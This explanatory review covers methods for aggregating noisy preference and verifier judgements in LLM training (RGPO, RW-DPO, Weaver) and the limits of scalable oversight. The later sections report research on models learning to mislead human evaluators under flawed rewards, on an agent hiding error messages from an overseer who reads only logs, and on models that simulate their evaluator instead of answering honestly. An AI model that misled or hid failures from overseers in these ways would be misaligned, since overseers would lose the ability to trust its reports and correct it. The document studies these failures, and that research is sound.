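Researchers combined the Bradley–Terry formula with annotator reliability long before they applied either to chatbots. In Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, each annotator follows the formula with a personal probability and otherwise follows its reverse. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compared it with later methods, including their own. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older, modelling reliability raised ranking accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions, which probably left little to gain. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.0%. Modelling reliability helped much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data.

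*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to language-model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. RGPO discards the pairs it classifies as ties and trains on the others.

It also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Let P be the share of votes for A, ignoring ties and weighting each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability. The consistency of the pair is

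s = 1 + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A vote of three to two among equally reliable annotators gives only 0.03. The weight in training is ½·[tanh(s/λ) + 1], where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. An evenly split pair still has a weight of one half, so a unanimous pair can count at most twice as much.

Huang and colleagues trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). The baselines, DPO and its variants SimPO and IPO, used a plain vote of the annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method, by a median of 2.4 percentage points. Eight of the gains were statistically significant.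 On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, RGPO improved scores in ten of the 12 combinations.

The largest gains came where baseline training had made the model much worse. Training Llama 3 on HelpSteer2 with SimPO lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%, which is still lower than with no preference training.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from knowing which annotators to trust. With DPO on MultiPref, the full RGPO method gained 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. It gained 1.9 without the consistency weights and only 0.2 without the reliability estimates, which suggests that the estimates matter. But RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated the first annotation of every pair in that dataset as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on.

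Another possible explanation is that RGPO trains on fewer contested pairs. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% under a plain vote to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Just removing the pairs annotators said they were least confident about produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard, though only a fifth of its gain on AlpacaEval 2.

Discarding contested pairs could make rare failures harder to fix, because annotators tend to disagree about subtle errors. And if most annotators choose the worse answer on some kind of question, RGPO will give those pairs more weight because the annotators agree. Such a problem would barely change the published win rates. If a model that had won half of its comparisons on 2% of requests began losing all of them, its overall win rate would fall by only one percentage point.

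### Weighting each comparison

Many preference datasets contain one verdict per pair and no annotator names, which leaves Dawid–Skene nothing to work with. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate the reliability of each comparison instead. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the recorded choice, their method, RW-DPO, assumes

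P(recorded choice) = w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p).

This is the flip formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for every comparison. A comparison with a weight of 1 counts as recorded, one with a weight of ½ has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 counts as reversed. Because each comparison has its own weight, RW-DPO adds a penalty that keeps the weight at 1 unless the model gives the recorded choice a very low probability. It first trains with plain DPO, lowers the weights of the comparisons that the resulting model ranks the other way, retrains with those weights, and repeats.

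Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can do with one verdict per pair. Suppose the true reward gap d is known and a comparison is as likely to have been flipped as not. The best possible test for a flip is then wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair with a true preference of 90% produces an unexpected verdict 10% of the time, even without flips. This rate falls to 1% when the true preference is 99%. On closer pairs, an unexpected verdict may be either a flip or the ordinary variation that the formula allows.

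Simulations confirm that RW-DPO is good at finding flips on clear-cut pairs. It flagged 95% of them and only 0.8% of the correct labels. The angle between the learned preferences and the true ones fell from 0.150 with DPO to 0.092, close to the 0.078 that correct labels would give. Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature were much more damaging. RW-DPO reduced the angle only from 0.591 to 0.566, whereas correct labels would have given 0.153.

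This weakness comes from the method's starting point, plain DPO. In a region where 70% of comparisons are flipped, plain DPO learns to prefer the worse answers. RW-DPO then identifies the correct labels as likely errors and lowers their weights. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that feature-dependent flips can lead the first round of training to a wrong solution even when they are a minority, and that RW-DPO then stays close to it.

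They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons after flipping 10% to 30% of the labels at random. They used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. Averaged over the three flip rates, the win rate was 40.7% for DPO, 36.8% for cDPO, 45.3% for rDPO and 54.1% for RW-DPO. RW-DPO also had a win rate of 52.8% when they flipped no labels, so some of its advantage doesn't come from correcting the flips they added.

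RW-DPO was much worse at finding flipped comparisons here than in the simulations. It flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped comparisons and 11% to 13% of the others. If only 2% of comparisons were flipped and these rates stayed the same, about 5% of the comparisons it flagged would be flipped.

A rival method, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), did equally well without locating the flips. It treats each comparison as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie, which may mean that both answers are equally bad. The model's current preferences determine the mixture. In Luo and colleagues' test, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 54.0%, but the share of its corrections that fell on flipped comparisons was the same as the flip rate, as if it had chosen them at random. RW-DPO's corrections fell on flipped comparisons 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as they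 would by chance. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the annotators' mistakes.

The table summarises the tests, none of which measured rare failures separately.

| Method | What it estimates | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Nothing; the analyst supplies one flip rate | UltraFeedback, 10–30% random flips | 45.3% win rate; DPO 40.7% |
| FA-DPO | Flip probability from features | UltraFeedback, 40% feature-dependent flips | 70.8% ranking accuracy; DPO 51.9% |
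| RGPO | A confusion matrix for each annotator | MultiPref and HelpSteer2, no added flips | Median gain of 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| RW-DPO | A weight for each comparison | UltraFeedback, 10–30% random flips | 54.1% win rate; DPO 40.7% |
| PLC-DPO | Right, reversed or tied, for each comparison | 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark | 60.5% win rate against DPO; next-best method 55.5% |

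### When annotators want different things

All of these methods assume that each pair has one true preference. Suppose instead that 80% of annotators like short answers and 20% like detailed ones, and that everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time. A reliability model would treat the short answer as correct and estimate that the minority is right only 10% of the time. It would then count a minority vote for the detailed answer as evidence for the short one.

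The problem can also affect questions where tastes don't matter. If length is relevant to only a fifth of the pairs, and everyone is 90% accurate on the rest, the minority's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. A model with a single accuracy per annotator would then give each minority vote about half the weight of a majority vote, even on factual questions where the two groups are equally reliable.

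Sometimes no single set of rewards can represent a group's preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Fitting each preference requires a reward gap of ln 2 (about 0.69), but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that distinguishing answers more finely can expose a reward model to more of these cycles. In the paper's experiments, a representation of intermediate size often fitted the preferences best.

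A personalised reward model learns separate rewards for each person or group. In the length example, it would give the short answer an advantage of 2.2 for the majority and a disadvantage of 2.2 for the minority. A distributional reward model uses one model for everybody but predicts a range of rewards, so a developer can see that 20% of people would object. An ordinary reward model would give the short answer only an overall advantage of about 1.0.

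Both approaches are useful only if people have stable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. If their preferences had not changed and each choice was independent, this rate would mean they picked their favoured answer about 80% of the time.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some verdicts don't express a preference. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers given without any real opinion, preferences that people construct on the spot, failures of the rating task, and genuine preferences. They recommend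 excluding or down-weighting the first kind and reserving personalised and distributional methods for genuine preferences.

However, filtering out inconsistent annotators can skew the ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering or weighting improves reward models.

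### When one side is wrong

Some disagreements that look like differences in taste are factual mistakes. If a few annotators prefer the answer that names Jacob Zuma as president, a personalised reward model could learn to give those people out-of-date information. A distributional model would report their votes as a minority view. In a region where most annotators choose wrong answers, the correct answer would look like the minority taste.

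A developer can reduce this confusion by asking about correctness separately from preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for answers to legal questions. Four AI judges agreed on correctness in 94.2% of cases, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. They agreed on faithfulness, roughly whether an answer keeps to its sources, in 84.3% of cases. Repeating the labelling with other judges reversed the preferred answer in only 1.2% of pairs. The judges could still share mistakes, but a separate verdict on each answer can at least record that both answers are wrong. Reliability models suit these verdicts better than they suit preferences, because correctness is more likely than taste to have one true answer.

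Expert checks can then reveal a reversed region if somebody suspects where it is. Suppose experts always identify the better answer and check 50 comparisons from the region with a 70% flip rate. There is about a 99% chance that the recorded choice will be right in fewer than half of them. If the 50 checks were instead spread at random over all the data, about one would come from that region.

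## Does this work when the model is more capable than its overseers?

Expert checks can expose a region where most overseers are wrong, but only if the experts recognise the errors there. A model more capable than its overseers may make errors that no available expert can recognise.

Suppose again that all 200 errors in the running example fall within one group of 500 similar inputs, but that overseers can't tell these errors from correct work and flag 3% of both. Each overseer then raises about 15 flags in the group, the same as in any 500 correct outputs. Because the two rates are equal, even ten flags on the same output don't change the odds that it's an error, and giving some overseers more weight doesn't help. The group's error rate is 40%, but there is no way to calculate that from the verdicts.

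Sensitivity can also fall below the false-alarm rate, for instance if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones. If overseers flag only 1% of the errors, each overseer raises about 11 flags in the worst group, which makes it look slightly safer than the rest. In this case, a flag is weak evidence that an output is correct. An analyst who knew this could interpret the flags accordingly, but the verdicts aren't enough to establish it. Under the usual assumption that most overseers are better than chance, the analyst would instead treat a flag as evidence of an error.

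Overseers can sometimes easily check the work of a more capable model. For example, Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, can confirm a proof that its users could never have found. Oversight is difficult when no such check exists.

### Weaver: a label model for AI verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a label model on AI verifiers. For each question, its system, Weaver, tries to pick a correct answer from 100 generated by the same language model. It uses 33 verifiers, a mix of reward models and AI judges.

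Reward models score on different scales, so Weaver rescales their scores and converts each into a vote of "correct" or "wrong". It drops verifiers that vote the same way too often. The researchers supply the right answer for 1% of the questions, about five to ten per dataset. Weaver uses these answers to choose the cut-offs for the votes and to estimate the base rate x.

It then estimates each verifier's reliability from pairwise agreement. Write yⱼ for the share of answers that verifier j flags as wrong, and oⱼₗ for the share that verifiers j and l both flag. If verifiers err independently, the sensitivities and false-alarm rates should make both of these differences close to zero:

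oⱼₗ − [x·sⱼsₗ + (1 − x)·fⱼfₗ]

yⱼ − [x·sⱼ + (1 − x)·fⱼ].

Weaver searches for the values of s and f that minimise the sum of squared differences over all verifiers and pairs, with matching terms for the answers that verifiers approve. It needs the labelled questions because pairs of overseers can't determine the base rate. It then uses these estimates to compute the probability that each answer is correct, as in the E-step of the Dawid–Skene model, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

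The table shows the share of questions with a correct final answer, averaged over four sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote the answers.

| Way of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
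| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

Part of Weaver's lead over the ten reward models comes from using more verifiers. Weaver beat a plain average of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points. Adding verifiers helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

The labelled questions matter more than you might expect from so few, because each known answer automatically marks 100 attempts as right or wrong. Five questions therefore supply 500 labels. Attempts at an open-ended task, such as writing a report, can't be marked this way. Weaver averaged 79.0% with a fixed cut-off instead of one chosen from labels. The paper gives inconsistent results for 1% labelling, with 84.5% in one comparison and 87.5% in another.

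Choosing one correct answer is much easier than finding every error. If 60 of the 100 answers are right, Weaver succeeds whenever its top choice is one of those 60, even if it ranks the other 99 in random order. Someone looking for errors has to identify all 40 wrong ones. When all 100 answers are wrong, as they were for 19% of the questions in the hardest dataset, Weaver still returns one of them.

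Errors were also common in these tests, with the first answer wrong on 17% to 57% of questions, depending on the dataset. Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a very difficult dataset where correct answers were scarce. Finding a few errors among thousands of correct outputs is the same problem with correct and incorrect answers swapped, so Weaver would probably have trouble with that too.

Weaver's results don't show that weak verifiers can oversee a much stronger model, because most of the verifiers were similar in size to the model that wrote the answers. When the model and its verifiers all had at most about 8 billion parameters, Weaver's average accuracy was 70.0%, although at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 97.4% of questions. The verifiers often failed to recognise a correct answer when there was one.

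### Training can make errors harder to spot

An overseer's sensitivity can change, because developers train models on overseers' judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in human evaluators. The study used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long texts by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

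They trained the first model in two ways, using either a reward model built from people's evaluations of similar arguments or one built from votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which imitates how people usually check code. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

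| Training signal | Errors caught, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of similar arguments | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for errors caught cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

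In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training, with an overall error rate of 58.5%. If their 34.9% sensitivity holds for all of the model's errors, they rejected a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, unless the model was wrong on more than about 78% of questions. That is unlikely when each question has only two options, so their sensitivity probably did fall below their false-alarm rate. On the programs, sensitivity fell but stayed above the false-alarm rate.

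The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But the wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' answers improved and their errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

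The study used small models by 2026 standards, set tight time limits, and didn't compare evaluators of different ability. The effect could be much larger or smaller for current models. OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025 suggests that user approval can still mislead a developer, though nobody measured whether users had become worse at spotting errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 theoretical paper, derives conditions under which bias in preference data changes a trained model's behaviour.

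### Why correct verdicts in training may not be enough

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about training a model to answer questions honestly. They define an honest answer as the one the model itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its evaluator would consider true.

The first theorem applies when an evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict. The model must repeat those mistakes to earn the highest possible reward, so every model that earns it is an evaluation simulator. The same reasoning applies to any predictable mistakes left in training labels produced by Dawid–Skene or another aggregation method.

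The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in the training data but would miss subtle bugs in harder programs. A model that reports whether code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's verdict would earn the same reward in training. Training that rewards only the model's answers may therefore produce either.

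This doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Both theorems concern idealised models that behave optimally under any change in conditions, and the second doesn't cover training methods that favour honest models for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest using the model's internal activity as a source of feedback, but that is also difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a detector of this kind that had found planted flaws in another model's code almost perfectly. On their own trained model, it did little better than chance.

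The second theorem also limits what gold labels can establish. Experts can supply these labels only for work they can check, and a model that does well on that work may behave differently on the rest.

### Overseers who see only part of the work

An overseer can also miss an error because they can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI agent that installs software while the overseer reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log shows nothing about an installation, the overseer can't tell whether the agent hid a failed attempt or never made one.

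Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overseer values a visible error at −5, a skipped installation at 0 and a hidden error at −6. An overseer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides an error will value that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. This is much better than the −5 for a visible error, so training favours hiding errors, even though a hidden error is the worst outcome. Training would continue to favour hiding them until the overseer thought that silence meant a hidden error at least 83% of the time.

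Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when an agent wastes effort on looking good. For example, if the overseer suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to print long logs that the overseer would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems occurs if what the overseer sees is fully determined by what happened and training on the overseer's judgements leads to a behaviour that isn't truly the best.

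Redundancy can't solve this, because a hundred overseers who read the same log would all lack the same information.

### Modelling what the overseer believes

A confusion matrix records how often an overseer is wrong. Lang and colleagues consider a more detailed model, which records what the overseer thinks happened. Let G(h) be the true value of a sequence of events h, and let B(h | o) be the probability that the overseer assigns to h after observing o. The overseer then judges o by

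Σₕ B(h | o)·G(h).

Ordinary training treats this as the true value of whatever the agent did. An analyst who knew B could instead try to solve for G, but the solution may not be unique. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. Even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the overseer's beliefs, the analyst could not rule out a G that greatly rewards suppression.

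Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated overseer in four versions of their examples. Ordinary training never led to the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs led to it in three of the four versions, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback hadn't determined G.

Nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as "the code works" or "the code has a security hole". The value of an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the overseer likes or dislikes it. The overseer's judgement is the same sum, but over the features they believe are present.

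In a simplified version of one of their examples, an overseer gives a score of 1 to a program that seems to work, and −4 to one that seems to work but has an obvious security hole, so the overseer values a security hole at −5. If the first program also had a security hole, which the overseer missed, its proper score would be −4. An analyst can therefore use the overseer's mistaken score if they know what the overseer believed.

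This approach still needs a way to detect the security hole that the overseer missed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a highly capable AI model to identify the features actually present. They suggest representing what the overseer notices by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call part of this speculative and report no experiments. It is unclear whether a model that imitates a person's answers also represents that person's beliefs internally.

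The method also needs the overseer to recognise each kind of bad feature at least some of the time, though not every time. If no overseer ever noticed a security hole, the scores would be consistent with a person who liked security holes. A model far more capable than its overseers could make kinds of error that none of them ever recognise.

### Better verdicts

Aggregation can pool what several overseers know, but it can't add information that none of their verdicts reflect. Critiques, debate and task decomposition instead change what an overseer knows before the overseer gives a verdict. A critique explains what may be wrong with an output. In a debate, AI models argue for opposite answers. Decomposition divides a hard question into smaller ones that a person may be able to answer.

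Such help is useful for finding errors only if it raises sensitivity more than the false-alarm rate. In the group of 500 inputs with 200 undetected errors, raising sensitivity from 3% to 20% would increase each overseer's flags from about 15 to 49, and the group would stand out. If the help only made overseers more suspicious, so that they flagged 20% of everything, each would raise 100 flags in the group and still be unable to tell errors from correct outputs.

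Showing people an AI model's conclusion often makes them rely on it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways to help people rate sentences in cases where the AI assistant wasn't confident. People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its judgement with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. A debate, evidence without a judgement, and a search tool avoided this problem. But none of the three changed people's accuracy on the cases the assistant got wrong, where an independent overseer is most valuable.

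*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people its top two answers made them much more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. Asking people to answer smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't produce this difference. This suggests that people over-relied on the model less, but it doesn't establish that they found more errors.

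Both studies divide cases by whether the assistant was right, which doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. An assistant can be wrong by approving a bad output or by criticising a good one. Help from a single AI model can also lead previously independent overseers to make the same mistakes.

The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for a court to rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement. People who used it accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

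### When the experts settle it among themselves

In debate, the overseer must choose between two skilled arguments, which may be as hard as answering the original question. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most favourable results for debate come from tests where the debaters could read material that the judge couldn't. When the judge has the same material, debate can do worse than asking the judge to answer without one.

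One alternative to standard debate lets two AI consultants change their positions. They identify the exact point on which they disagree, examine the evidence, and either agree or leave that point to a weaker judge. On expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

The judge need not have become any better at recognising errors. If the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, as Jiang and colleagues assume in their analysis, the judge's accuracy is approximately

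P(consultants agree on the right answer) + q·P(consultants still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer 55% of the time, agree on a wrong one 25% of the time and otherwise remain divided. A judge who picks sides at random would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% in a debate where one side is always right.

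The method can therefore produce better answers without producing better flags. In this example, the consultants agree on the wrong answer in 25% of cases, and the judge accepts it every time. An analyst looking for failure regions should record the initial disagreements, because the final verdicts no longer show them. The analysis also assumes that the consultants are honest and that at least one of them starts with the right answer. An overseer of a more capable model may be unable to check these assumptions.

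### Asking the right question

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If 2% of assessments were wrong and these rates stayed the same, about 8% of the experts' objections would be justified.

The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI judge's assessment, but their revisions revealed almost none of what they had noticed. They revised 21% of their ratings where the assessment contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Treating a revision as a sign of an error would have given a Youden's J of only 0.04, compared with 0.34 for the same experts' answers to the direct question about the same assessments.
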